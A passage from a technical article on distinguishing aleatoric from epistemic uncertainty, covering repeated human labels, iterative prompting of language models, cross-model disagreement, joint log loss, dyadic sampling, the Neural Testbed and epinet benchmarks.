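| All 0.5 | 0.0035 | 0.0018 | 0.0012 | 0.0008 |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 0.0035 | 0.0024 | 0.0021 | 0.0020 |
| 0, 0.5 or 1 | 0.0035 | 0.0026 | 0.0031 | 0.0042 |
| Anything from 0 to 1, equally likely | 0.0033 | 0.0028 | 0.0031 | 0.0038 |

Five labels per input beat two in every row, because five labels contain ten pairs and two contain only one. Beyond five, having fewer inputs starts to matter, and the benefit of more labels per input depends on how the label rates vary, which isn't known in advance. If each new input is expensive, as an X-ray is, the best number of labels per input is higher.

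But labeling each input more than once makes the marginal prediction less precise. In the last row, its standard error is 15% higher with two labels per input, and 53% higher with five, than with the same total number of labels at one per input. A network trained from scratch also needs enough different inputs to learn what a rabbit looks like. A reasonable default is therefore to collect two labels each for as many training inputs as possible, and about five each for a smaller set used to correct the model afterwards.

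Pairs of labels are enough to correct an existing ensemble. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues, 2026) adds a little random noise to the mean and variance that a model reports. It then fits two smooth functions of these noisy numbers: one predicts the first label, and the other predicts whether both labels are "rabbit". The first function gives the corrected mean, and subtracting its square from the second gives the corrected variance. Two drawings with the same mean can therefore keep different variances, which grouping by the mean alone would not allow.

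The remaining error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n for n pairs, so halving it takes about four times as many pairs. In a simulation with a badly undertrained ensemble, 20,000 pairs raised the correlation between the reported and true variances from 0.10 to 0.74. Ciosek and colleagues also tested the method on real labels, using 300 items about the weather with 20 votes each. They tried to find items on which two new people would disagree. Among the top 5% of items, the method found 46 disagreements per 100, compared with 31 when they corrected only the mean and 50 for a perfect ranking. Because they had constructed the model's scores to make simpler methods fail, the gain on an ordinary model may be much smaller.

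More than two labels per input are needed when the quantity of interest depends on higher moments. For Shannon entropy, the CIFAR-10H results suggest at least ten. A decision that depends on a run of labels requires at least as many labels per input as the run contains, so predicting whether four reviewers will all approve an item requires at least four. It also helps to set aside a few hundred inputs with 20 to 50 labels each for testing, because their label rates are known precisely enough to check the model's predictions for pairs and longer runs.

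## Asking a language model again with an earlier answer in view

Users of a language model can rarely retrain it, and seldom have two independent answers to every question. But they can ask a question twice, including an earlier answer in the second prompt, and see whether the model's probabilities change.

A model's probabilities for a single prompt can be split between answers either because several are valid or because the model lacks information. A model asked to name a city in the UK might answer "London" half the time and "Manchester" the other half. Asked when a little-known painter died, it might split its answers evenly between 1912 and 1921. Both cities are correct and at most one of the years is, but each answer has a probability of 0.5. Semantic entropy, a common score that groups answers by meaning before calculating their entropy, is still 1 bit for both questions.

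*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports this effect in language models. When a question has several valid answers, correct responses get higher uncertainty scores, so their scores overlap more with those of wrong responses. A system that withholds uncertain answers will either withhold many correct ones or give more wrong ones.

### The procedure

Yadkori and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, proposed a way to separate the two cases in *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (2024). Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, set out the same steps with formulas:

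1. Sample several answers to the question and record the probability that the model gives to each.
2. For each answer, write a new prompt that presents it as an answer to the question and then asks the question again.
3. Record the probabilities that the model now gives to all the sampled answers.
4. Add up the probabilities of answers that mean the same thing, and rescale the results so that they sum to 1.
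5. Multiply each answer's original probability by the new probabilities that follow it. This gives a joint table.
6. Calculate the mutual information between the first and second answers.

Suppose that when the model is shown a year, it repeats that year with probability 0.9, but that showing it a city doesn't change its probabilities for the cities.

| Pair of answers | Year of death (1912 or 1921) | City in the UK (London or Manchester) |
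|---|---|---|
| First option, then first option | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| First option, then second option | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Second option, then first option | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Second option, then second option | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| **Mutual information** | **0.53 bits** | **0 bits** |

The marginal predictions are the same in both columns, but only the answers about the year depend on each other. A system using this score would withhold the year and name a city.

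Mutual information ignores the direction of the dependence, so it can suggest ignorance where there is none. With "London" already in the prompt, a model may treat the repeated question as a request for a different city and give "London" again with a probability of only 0.2. The mutual information is then 0.28 bits, although the model lacks no knowledge. The pair covariance exposes the error because it is negative (0.10 − 0.25 = −0.15), and no belief about a fixed label rate can produce a negative covariance for two identical answers.

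### What the lower bound assumes

Yadkori and colleagues prove that the mutual information is a lower bound on a certain measure of epistemic uncertainty. They assume that true answers are independent of one another, so that in the process the model should imitate, one answer to a question would not change the probabilities of the next. Let Q be the model's joint table and P the true one. The measure is the KL divergence of Q from P, and because P is a product of its marginals, it splits into three parts:

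KL(Q, P) = mutual information in Q + KL(Q₁, P₁) + KL(Q₂, P₂)

Q₁ and Q₂ are the model's probabilities for the first and second answers, and P₁ and P₂ are the true probabilities. We don't know P, so we can't calculate the last two terms, but neither can be negative. The total is therefore at least as large as the mutual information, which we can calculate from the model's output alone.

A low score proves little, because the score is only a lower bound. A model that is certain the painter died in 1921 will give that year whatever the prompt contains, so its mutual information is 0 even if the painter died in 1912.

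A high score alone also doesn't show that the model lacks information about the answer. Suppose a model has exactly the right probabilities for the two cities but copies the answer in the prompt 20% of the time. After "London" it outputs "London" with probability 0.6, which gives a mutual information of 0.03 bits. The theorem correctly implies that the joint table is wrong, but the model's probabilities for the original question are still right. To conclude that the model lacks information, one must also assume that it changed its prediction because it treated the earlier answer as evidence.

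### Repeated answers and the first experiments

Before testing the score, Yadkori and colleagues examined how repeating an answer many times in a prompt affects a model's predictions. When asked for the capital of the UK, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro kept nearly all its probability on London even after the prompt stated many times that an answer was Paris. When asked for Ireland's national instrument, it initially divided its probability between the harp, which is correct, and the uilleann pipes. Repeating the pipes in the prompt reduced the harp's probability to nearly zero. When a question had several valid answers, repeating one did not reduce the probability of the others to nearly zero.

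This is the pattern the method requires, but it isn't quite how someone should learn from testimony. Ten independent people who all name the pipes are much better evidence than one person who names them ten times. Repeating a sentence in a prompt adds no information, so the further rise in probability each time looks more like susceptibility to repetition than inference.

The main experiments used two collections of trivia questions, TriviaQA and AmbigQA, and a set of questions with many correct answers, built from the dictionary database WordNet. Yadkori and colleagues compared mutual information with semantic entropy, with the probability of the most likely answer, and with asking the model to verify its own answer. On the trivia questions, most of which have one answer, mutual information and semantic entropy performed about equally well. Mutual information did better once the questions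 with many answers were mixed in. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, likewise describe its benefit on ordinary single-answer questions as limited. This is to be expected, because if only one answer can be right, all the spread across meanings comes from ignorance, which entropy already measures. The extra prompts are worth running mainly when a system receives both kinds of question and can't tell them apart.

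In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on single tokens, the words or word fragments that a model predicts one at a time. For each of a model's most likely next tokens, they put a copy of the text ending in that token before the original text and measured how far the model's entropy fell. They first trained a small model on artificial questions, some with a fixed answer that the model could memorise and others with a new answer drawn each time. The model learned to copy an answer from the prompt only for questions with a fixed answer, and it did so whether or not the answer in the prompt was right.

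Real text has no such clear division, so they used a larger model as a stand-in for the truth. If the larger model was confident where the smaller one was not, they counted the uncertainty as epistemic. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen case of one kind above a randomly chosen case of the other. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. With LLaMA models, the test's AUC was 0.61 to 0.71, against 0.52 to 0.56 for the smaller model's entropy alone. With Pythia models, its AUC was only 0.53 or 0.54, no better than entropy.

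The LLaMA result depended on a marker for the start of a new document. In one comparison, AUC was 0.68 with the marker between the two copies and 0.56 without it. Language models learn from documents in which the same author often repeats a phrase, so an answer earlier in the same document can make a repetition likely even when the question has many answers. The marker makes the second copy look more like an independent source, as a joint prediction for two independent labels requires.

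### Deference and copying

Johnson and colleagues trained a small model on pairs of statements about π, so the training data determined how much one answer should reveal about another. An ordinary language model has had no such training, so it may repeat an earlier answer because the prompt seems to present it as correct, even if it would have answered correctly without it.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, measured how seeing its first answer affects a model's final choice. They asked Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, to choose between two latitudes for a city, then prompted it again for a final choice. The second prompt either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx". It also stated another model's accuracy and either hid that model's answer or showed it agreeing or disagreeing with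 the first. Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first choice was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible.

The model's first answer contained no new information, so seeing it should not have affected the model's confidence. But when the model received no advice, it was overconfident by 0.21 on average if it saw the answer, and by almost nothing if it did not. A prompt that presents a sampled answer as the model's own would therefore create dependence between answers that is unrelated to what the model has left to learn.

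Presenting the earlier answer as another model's leads to a different error. Gemma lowered its confidence about 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule requires when the other model disagreed, but raised it only 1.1 times as much as required when the other model agreed. Suppose Gemma is 70% confident and the other model is right 70% of the time. Agreement, which has a probability of 0.58, should raise Gemma's confidence to 0.84, and disagreement should lower it to 0.5. Weighted by their probabilities, these shifts cancel, as Bayes' rule requires. With the measured ratios, Gemma's confidence would drop by about 0.12 on average, so its current confidence would be inconsistent with how it reacts to advice.

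Simple copying doesn't explain all of this. In a further test, the model was asked which of two numbers was even, a task it could do perfectly, but the prompt showed the wrong number as its first answer. The model changed that answer in 74.5% of trials, compared with 8.8% when the prompt showed its real first answer, so it was evidently using the question. It still kept an obvious error about a quarter of the time, although the advice in some of the prompts may have contributed.

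Anyone using iterative prompting can run a similar check with the prompt wording they plan to use. They can show the model wrong answers to questions it reliably gets right and record how often it repeats those answers, which should be hardly ever. If it often repeats them, high mutual information on other questions may also come from deference to the answer shown.

### Whether the answers match any fixed belief

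De Finetti's theorem implies that a joint table built from successive answers describes a belief about a label rate if the answers are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability doesn't depend on their order. Nothing in a language model's design guarantees this, because its predictions can depend on the order of the text in its prompt.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a consequence of exchangeability, the martingale property. They gave models a series of 50 coin tosses and let them generate more. If the property holds, then over many simulated series:

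- The average of the later tosses equals the average of the first new one.
- The covariance between two tosses does not depend on how far apart they are.

If the average drifts, the model's prediction is changing merely because its own output has been added to its input. The second condition matters because the covariance is the estimate of Var(θ). If the covariance depends on the distance between tosses, there is no single estimate, and the division into epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty depends on which pair of tosses one uses.

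The tests covered Llama 2, Mistral, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Most models, though not GPT-4, passed when they generated 25 further tosses, but failures were more frequent with 100. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both deviated from the Bayesian reference in a task that described patients' symptoms and diseases. For coin tosses, the uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 also shrank more slowly than it should as the number of observed tosses grew. The larger GPT-3 did better than GPT-3.5, which did better than GPT-4. Falck and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse because of instruction tuning, the training that makes a model follow requests. If so, the models people normally use to answer questions may be less suitable for this method than the same models before instruction tuning.

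Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) reply to this criticism in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*. They accept that order changes the predictions but argue that what matters is how much this increases log loss. They prove that the expected log loss from using one arbitrary order equals the log loss of the average prediction over all orders, plus a penalty that is never negative. Suppose the right prediction is 0.7, and a model gives 0.6 for one order of the examples and 0.8 for the other. The average is exactly right, so using a single order adds about 0.036 bits to the expected log loss.

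The measured costs were small for simple sequences. After 256 random zeros and ones, Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters lost 0.020 and 0.011 bits per prediction relative to exact Bayesian inference. With four symbols instead of two, they lost 0.039 and 0.022 bits. (The scored predictions included a 1% share of a uniform distribution, to rule out probabilities of zero.)

This is good evidence that the models predict such sequences well, but it doesn't make the inference from two successive answers reliable. The smaller model's probabilities for zeros and ones were off by about 0.04 on average. After 256 balanced observations, one more should move the prediction by only about 0.002. So a model can have a low log loss even when its errors are twenty times larger than the shift we want to measure.

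When the prompt contains several earlier answers, averaging the model's predictions over different orders of those answers is a partial remedy. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) shuffles the labelled examples in the prompt and averages the predictions, which brought a model's behaviour closer to Bayesian inference on a synthetic classification problem. Averaging can't help when there is only one earlier answer, because there is nothing to shuffle.

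### Generated code

Sharma and David adapted semantic entropy and iterative prompting to programming problems. They grouped programs by behaviour, because two programs can look different and do the same thing. Their software searched for an input on which two programs gave different results and treated the programs as equivalent if it found none within ten seconds. They also adjusted probabilities for length, because long programs have extremely small probabilities.

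They sampled five programs for each problem and calculated the correlation between each uncertainty score and the share of tests that the top-ranked program passed. A useful score has a strongly negative correlation. These are the results for easy problems:

| Score | GPT-3.5 | CodeGen 6B |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy over groups of programs | −0.56 | −0.24 |
| The same, treating all samples as equally likely | −0.51 | −0.31 |
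| Mutual information from iterative prompting | −0.22 | −0.17 |

Sharma and David suggest that mutual information did worse because the problems were unambiguous, so there was little aleatoric uncertainty to remove. Different correct programs already fall into one group, as different wordings of the same fact do.

The entropy score is unusual because the printed formula adds up the negative logarithms of the groups' probabilities without weighting them. In the paper's own example, three groups with probabilities of 0.9995, 0.0004 and 0.0001 get a score of 7.4, although their ordinary entropy is less than 0.01 bits. The score therefore depends heavily on how many different behaviours appear among the five programs. That may be a good signal in itself, and the version with equal probabilities also works with models whose probabilities aren't available. For well-specified programming tasks,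 grouping samples by behaviour is the better of the two methods, and it needs no second round of prompts.

### Predicting a respondent's missing answers

In an opinion poll or a school test, the epistemic uncertainty is about a particular person, and that person's earlier answers are real evidence. Wang and colleagues built a system for this setting that chooses questions by simulating a respondent's missing answers.

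They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on complete records from earlier respondents, scoring it only on the answers, not the questions. The model therefore learned from data how much one answer reveals about another. The log loss rewards a large shift in the prediction when a wrong answer about decimals usually precedes other wrong answers about decimals, and penalises any shift when people's answers to two questions are unrelated. This discourages the model from simply deferring to earlier answers, a tendency that goes unchecked without fine-tuning.

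In each trial, the system chose from 20 questions to ask and then predicted the answers to 5 others. As it collected answers, its confidence and accuracy both rose and stayed close to each other. Choosing questions adaptively had the largest advantage over choosing them at random when the respondent gave answers that few people give. The approach suits organisations with many past records of the same kind, such as a tutoring service. It offers little for isolated factual questions, where there is no respondent whose other answers could help.

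### Disagreement between language models

None of these methods reliably catches a model that gives the same wrong answer every time. Hamidieh and colleagues, most of them at MIT and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, compare the model with others instead. Their method samples answers from the model in question and from a few models of similar size, then measures how similar the answers are in meaning:

- Aleatoric uncertainty is the average dissimilarity between two answers from the model itself.
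- Total uncertainty is the average dissimilarity between one of its answers and one from another model.
- Epistemic uncertainty is the total minus the aleatoric part.

The table shows the results if we count two answers as either the same (dissimilarity 0) or different (dissimilarity 1).

| Model's answers | Other models' answers | Aleatoric | Total | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1921 | Always 1921 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
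| Always 1921 | Always 1912 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| London or Manchester, equally often | The same | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always London | Always Manchester | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the second row, the models confidently disagree, which iterative prompting misses. The last row is a false alarm because the models prefer different valid answers.

Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks, using another model to judge which answers were correct. They compared total uncertainty, based on two answers from each of the five models, with aleatoric uncertainty, based on ten answers from one model. On every task, total uncertainty was better on average at separating wrong answers from right ones. Its AUC was higher by 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and by 0.13 on translation from German. Even among the 5% of answers on which a model was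 most consistent, wrong answers had higher epistemic uncertainty than right ones. This is evidence against an earlier practice of consulting other models only when the first one seems unsure.

The method needs only text, so it also works with commercial models whose probabilities are not available. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, it raised AUC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o, but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models are much less capable than those of late 2026, which may make different errors.

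The choice of comparison models matters because slightly altered copies of one model would mostly repeat its mistakes. MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* reports that using models from different companies worked better than the more complex approaches the researchers tried. Such models can still share training data and therefore errors, so when they agree on an error, their agreement is falsely reassuring, as it is in an ensemble.

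Cross-model disagreement suits factual questions and translation, where correct models tend to give nearly the same answer. It was least informative for summaries, since a text can have many good summaries and the models differed in which texts they summarised well. *Why Don't You Know?* finds that models often settle on one interpretation of an underspecified question and answer it consistently, so their uncertainty scores are lower on these questions than on questions they get wrong. Comparing models would help only if they settled on different interpretations, and resolving the disagreement would then require a clearer question rather than more knowledge.

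## Scoring joint predictions

Ensembles, models trained on pairs and repeated prompts can all produce joint predictions that are wrong. The usual way to check a joint prediction against data is the joint log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labels people actually chose, taken together. For two labels of the same drawing:

joint log loss = −ln P(first label, second label)

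Lower is better. These are the losses for the two duck-rabbit tables, in nats:

| Joint prediction | The two labels agree | The two labels differ |
|---|---|---|
| **People are evenly split** | ln 4 ≈ 1.39 | ln 4 ≈ 1.39 |
| **Everyone agrees, answer not yet learned** | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | infinite |

One pair of matching labels is weak evidence about which table is right. If people are evenly split, two of them still agree half the time, and when they do, the wrong table has the lower loss. A single disagreement rules out the second table, which gave it a probability of 0. To keep losses finite, Osband and colleagues limited probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99 for some simple classifiers that can output exact zeros.

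Evaluating less extreme predictions requires many pairs. Under a uniform belief about the label rate, the log loss is ln 3 (1.10 nats) for a matching pair and ln 6 (1.79 nats) for a differing pair. The average loss is lower than the evenly split table's if more than about 58% of pairs match.

Joint log loss also falls when the marginal predictions improve, so a low value does not by itself show that a model has the dependence between labels right. It helps to compare the model's joint loss with the loss from multiplying its marginals together. In the earlier worked example, "rabbit" has a marginal probability of 0.7 and two "rabbits" have a joint probability of 0.55. If that table is correct, its average loss is 1.18 nats, against 1.22 for the multiplied marginals. The difference of 0.04 nats is the mutual information between the two labels. The loss difference varies a lot from pair to pair,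 so it takes about 200 pairs for the average difference to reach twice its standard error.

### Why the usual scores miss the difference

Accuracy, calibration error and marginal log loss use only the marginal prediction, which is 0.5 for "rabbit" in both tables. If half of all labels are "rabbit", each model's best guess is right half the time, its predictions are calibrated, and its marginal log loss is ln 2 per label. Adding more drawings to the test does not help distinguish the models, since each drawing contributes the same amount to both models' scores.

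Reporting an epistemic uncertainty alongside these scores doesn't test whether that uncertainty is accurate. *Score-Based Martingale Posteriors for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) lists accuracy, log loss and the mutual information between a label and the model's parameters among its predictive metrics. Accuracy and log loss compare single predictions with labels. Mutual information measures how much the sampled models disagree, but its formula contains no observed labels, so it cannot show whether they disagree by the right amount.

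### Choosing the inputs for a batch

Joint log loss can also score the labels of different inputs. One can draw ten test inputs at random and score the probability the model assigns to all ten labels together. This tests dependence only if some labels are informative about others, and they rarely are when the inputs are drawn at random from a large space.

*Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2022) uses a bag of coins to explain the problem. Each coin has its own unknown probability of heads, and all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely. One predictor learns from repeated tosses of a coin, while another always gives heads a probability of 0.5. Their joint predictions for a batch of tosses differ only if the same coin appears more than once.

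With 1,000 coins and ten random picks, a repeat occurs in only about 4% of batches. The better predictor's average advantage is about 0.0025 nats, out of a total loss of 6.9. Larger batches would contain more repeats, but the computation needed to estimate a model's joint probabilities grows exponentially with batch size.

The same thing happens when inputs never repeat exactly but similar inputs have related labels. Osband and colleagues tested logistic regression, in which the log-odds of a label are a weighted sum of the input's numbers. They compared the correct joint prediction with an uninformed one that gave every label an independent probability of 0.5. With five or more numbers per input, the uninformed prediction's error was still less than twice that of the correct one, even on batches of 10,000 random inputs.

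Repeating a single input throughout a batch makes dependence easy to see, but it misses a serious error. Suppose a model treats all coins as having the same unknown bias. It learns correctly from repeated tosses of one coin, so it scores perfectly on such a batch. But after seeing heads from one coin, it will also predict heads for all the others, which makes it useless for choosing between them.

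Dyadic sampling uses two inputs, so that a batch contains both related and unrelated labels:

1. Draw two inputs at random.
2. Fill each of ten places in the batch with one of the two, choosing at random each time.
3. Get a label for each place.
4. Calculate the joint log loss of the ten labels, and average it over many batches.

In the coin example, the better predictor's advantage rises to about 0.77 nats per batch, roughly 300 times its advantage with random picks. The model that treats all coins alike no longer gets a perfect score. With five tosses of each coin, its expected loss is about 0.57 nats higher than the better predictor's.

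Two inputs can still be too few. Suppose people always agree on the labels of three drawings, either none or exactly two of the drawings are known to be rabbits, and any two of the labels are independent. Together, two labels still determine the third, but a batch built from only two drawings can never reveal that dependence. Osband and colleagues acknowledge that a model could do very well under dyadic sampling and very poorly on large random batches. They argue that pairs are enough for most practical problems, and support this mathematically for Gaussian processes, where averages and covariances determine the whole distribution.

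A model could also exploit the repeats by detecting that an image appears several times and predicting matching labels, without any useful estimate of its own uncertainty. Osband and colleagues raise this objection in *Epistemic Neural Networks* and respond with a second version of the test, in which they randomly crop and flip each copy of a photograph so that no two are identical. Joint log losses rose for all the methods they compared, but their ranking stayed the same. This is good evidence that the original ranking did not depend on exact duplicates, although a model could still learn to recognise crops of the same photograph.

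### The Neural Testbed

The Neural Testbed, which DeepMind researchers released in 2021 and revised in 2022, avoids the shortage of repeated labels by generating its own data. Each input is a pair of numbers. A random neural network with two hidden layers of 50 units assigns probabilities to two possible labels for each input, and the benchmark draws labels from those probabilities. The researchers varied the amount of label noise and used between 1 and 1,000 training examples.

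The true label probabilities are known, so the benchmark can report an error, the KL divergence from those probabilities to the prediction, instead of a raw loss. Even exact Bayesian inference would not reach zero error, because it is also limited to the training data. The original version scores ten labels on ten random inputs, without repeating any input. This works because inputs with only two dimensions are often close together.

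Osband and colleagues tuned each method before comparing them:

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error for one label | Error for ten labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 79.3% | 0.078 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Plain ensemble | 79.2% | 0.079 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout (randomly switching off units) | 79.3% | 0.080 | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Hypermodel (weights generated from a random index) | 79.3% | 0.081 | 0.130 | 1.107 |
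| Ensemble with prior functions | 79.0% | 0.085 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Langevin sampling | 79.6% | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

Langevin sampling adds noise to the training steps and saves the network at many points, so the saved networks approximate draws from the Bayesian posterior. It had the lowest errors of both kinds but needed orders of magnitude more computation.

A single network multiplies its marginal predictions, so its expected error for ten labels is exactly ten times its error for one. The reported error is about 6% higher than that, presumably because of sampling error. The plain ensemble's error for ten labels is also slightly more than ten times its error for one, so its members' disagreement added almost nothing useful. The ensemble with prior functions has only 7.9 times as much error for ten labels as for one. Choosing between the two ensembles by accuracy or calibration error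 would have favored the plain one.

The comparison gives prior functions one advantage, because the researchers drew them from the same process that generated the data. The ensemble therefore started with exactly the right assumptions about the problem. Someone working with real photographs doesn't know the process that generated them.

The rankings did not depend much on the details of the generating network. When the researchers changed its width or activation function, the methods' joint errors stayed highly correlated with the original ones, but the correlation for marginal errors was sometimes negative. All the variants, however, were small random networks.

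Osband and colleagues later extended the benchmark to inputs with up to 100 dimensions. At 100 dimensions, the methods did not differ significantly on random batches of ten, but dyadic sampling separated them clearly. Prior functions also helped with larger training sets than they had in two dimensions, because the same amount of data is much sparser in 100 dimensions.

*Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization* (Kristiadi, Immer and colleagues, 2023) shows that the Laplace approximation, a Bayesian method, can do worse than a single network. The method trains one network and then fits a Gaussian distribution around its weights, with a width set by the curvature of the training loss. The paper tests two versions on seven of the benchmark's two-dimensional problems, with the error scaled so that giving both labels equal probability everywhere would score 1.

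| Method | Scaled error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.391 ± 0.171 | 91.6% |
| Plain ensemble | 0.381 ± 0.163 | 91.6% |
| Laplace, tuned during training | 0.567 ± 0.064 | 91.6% |
| Laplace, tuned after training | 0.643 ± 0.064 | 91.5% |

Kristiadi and colleagues call these results preliminary and could not explain them. One possible cause is the probit approximation, a formula for averaging a prediction over a Gaussian. Applying it to each input separately loses the dependence between labels. But that loss alone should not make the method worse than a single network with equally good marginals, and other approximations gave comparable results. In the same paper, Laplace approximations matched or beat a standard Gaussian process at searching for the minimum of an unknown function. A method that scores poorly on the benchmark may therefore still make good decisions on a different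 kind of problem.

### Epinets on ImageNet

The largest comparison in *Epistemic Neural Networks* uses ImageNet. Osband and colleagues trained 100 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, from different random starting points and combined them into ensembles of up to 100 members. They compared these ensembles with single ResNets of several sizes, with and without an epinet, the small attached network whose output varies with a random index.

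Adding an epinet to a ResNet hardly changed its classification error or marginal log loss. But under dyadic sampling, the combined model had a far lower joint log loss than the 100-member ensemble, even though it had fewer parameters than two ensemble members combined. It also beat four other uncertainty methods that the researchers had tuned for joint log loss. Results were similar on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs.

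These results are weaker evidence about separating the two kinds of uncertainty than they appear. ImageNet has one label per photograph, so the ten labels in a batch are copies of two. Suppose one of the two images is the duck-rabbit, and it appears five times, each time labeled "rabbit". A model that correctly predicts that labelers split evenly has a loss of 5 × ln 2, or 3.47 nats. A model that wrongly expects all labelers to agree, with duck and rabbit equally likely, has a loss of only 0.69 nats. The test therefore rewards treating all uncertainty as epistemic, just as training on copied labels does. Cropping and flipping the images does not change this, because each altered image keeps the original label.

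The problem is small for photographs that nearly everyone labels the same way. For those, the test shows that an epinet can represent what a classifier has not learned, but the test cannot show whether the epinet would recognise an ambiguous photograph. The comparison also used a plain ensemble, so some of the epinet's advantage may come from its prior function.

A good joint score doesn't guarantee sensible behaviour on unfamiliar images either. Lu, Osband and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts*, tested the same models on photographs chosen to fool a ResNet-50 and on artificially corrupted ones. Epinets again had much lower joint log losses, but their accuracy on the ResNet-fooling photographs was below 10%. On a third set, showing objects outside the training classes, all the models were overconfident, and epinets were little better than chance at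 telling these images from familiar ones.

### Do joint scores predict rewards?

The decision theorems guarantee good decisions only when joint predictions are very accurate, so we need experiments to find out whether the better of two imperfect models also earns more reward. Osband and colleagues tested this on a bandit problem with 1,000 actions. A random neural network determined each action's probability of a reward, and each agent made 50,000 choices by Thompson sampling. Agents whose method had a low joint error on the benchmark lost less reward. Marginal error had no significant correlation with the reward lost.

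*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) repeated the experiment with epinets included. These are the correlations between a method's error on the benchmark and the reward it lost:

| Error on the benchmark | Correlation with lost reward | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal, one label | −0.01 | −0.23 to 0.21 |
| Joint, ten labels | 0.73 | 0.65 to 0.81 |

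The same pattern appeared on bsuite, a collection of small reinforcement-learning tasks in which an action can affect later rewards. The methods differed most on tasks that required deliberate exploration. Only epinets and ensembles with prior functions consistently solved the large versions of those tasks.

The correlation of 0.73 is limited evidence of a general relationship, because it comes from repeated runs of only six methods, half of them with prior functions. Prior functions may improve both joint predictions and exploration, which would produce a correlation even if the joint score did little more than separate methods with prior functions from those without. The near-zero correlation for marginal error is unsurprising, because tuning had left the methods with almost the same marginal error. Still, the experiment shows that one could not have identified the better agents from their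 marginal scores.

### From synthetic problems to real data

In 2022, Osband and colleagues checked whether rankings from the benchmark carry over to ten real datasets, including wine ratings, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. Across seven methods, joint errors on synthetic and real data correlated at 0.94 (interval 0.86 to 0.99). The methods' marginal scores on the real data hardly differed. The networks were small. The real datasets had only one label per input, so this test also used copied labels.

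Joint log loss has not become a standard test since then. *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* (2025) uses it with dyadic batches of ten to evaluate uncertainty methods for choosing which data to label. But *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that different kinds of uncertainty-aware models still have no common evaluation.

*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence about real labels. It compares fourteen methods on images with repeated human labels, measuring each model's regret, which is how much its expected loss at an input exceeds that of the best possible prediction given the true label rates. Many common measures of epistemic uncertainty estimate this regret. For a Bayesian model, the expected regret is Var(θ) under squared error and mutual information under log loss.

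In their test, a model declines to predict on the inputs where its epistemic uncertainty is highest. If the uncertainty estimate is good, the regret on the remaining inputs falls quickly. Paplhám and colleagues then ranked the methods by this test and by three more common ones. The table shows how well the rankings agree, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The middle column gives the median for a group of image collections, of subjects such as plankton and trees. The last column is for photographs of faces with guesses of the person's age.

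| Ranking compared with the regret ranking | CIFAR-10H | Image collections | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret, from another training run | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Detecting unfamiliar images | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| Choosing which data to label | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Declining to answer when total error is likely | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

The regret ranking was fairly stable between training runs, so noise alone doesn't explain the low numbers. The tasks require different quantities. Unfamiliar images are rare in the training data, whether or not the model predicts them badly. The best input to label is the one that most improves predictions elsewhere. Even when Paplhám and colleagues used the true regret to choose which images to label, standard scores such as entropy generally worked better.

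The high agreement in the last row reflects a limit of the datasets. On most of them, the inputs with the highest total error also have the highest regret, so a method that measures only total uncertainty can do well at both tasks. The two rankings clearly differed on two image collections, so these could be used to test whether methods separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Current methods did poorly on these collections. Combining a method's aleatoric and epistemic estimates brought it only 4% and 9% closer to the ideal trade-off between total error and regret than using the better estimate alone.

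Rankings from synthetic problems thus seem to carry over to real data when researchers use the same score, but a ranking by one score is a poor guide to the ranking by another. The regret test also uses only the order of the uncertainties, so a method that reported a quarter of the correct variance for every input would get the same result as one that reported the correct variance. Joint log loss penalises this error, as does the second-order calibration test on CIFAR-10H, where an ensemble reported variances about a quarter of the correct size.

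### A checklist for reading papers

These questions help in judging a paper that says its method separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty:

1. Does any score compare the model with two or more labels at once, or with known label rates? Accuracy, calibration error and marginal log loss cannot test the separation.
2. Are the repeated labels independent, or copies of one label? With copies, a model gains by treating all uncertainty as epistemic.
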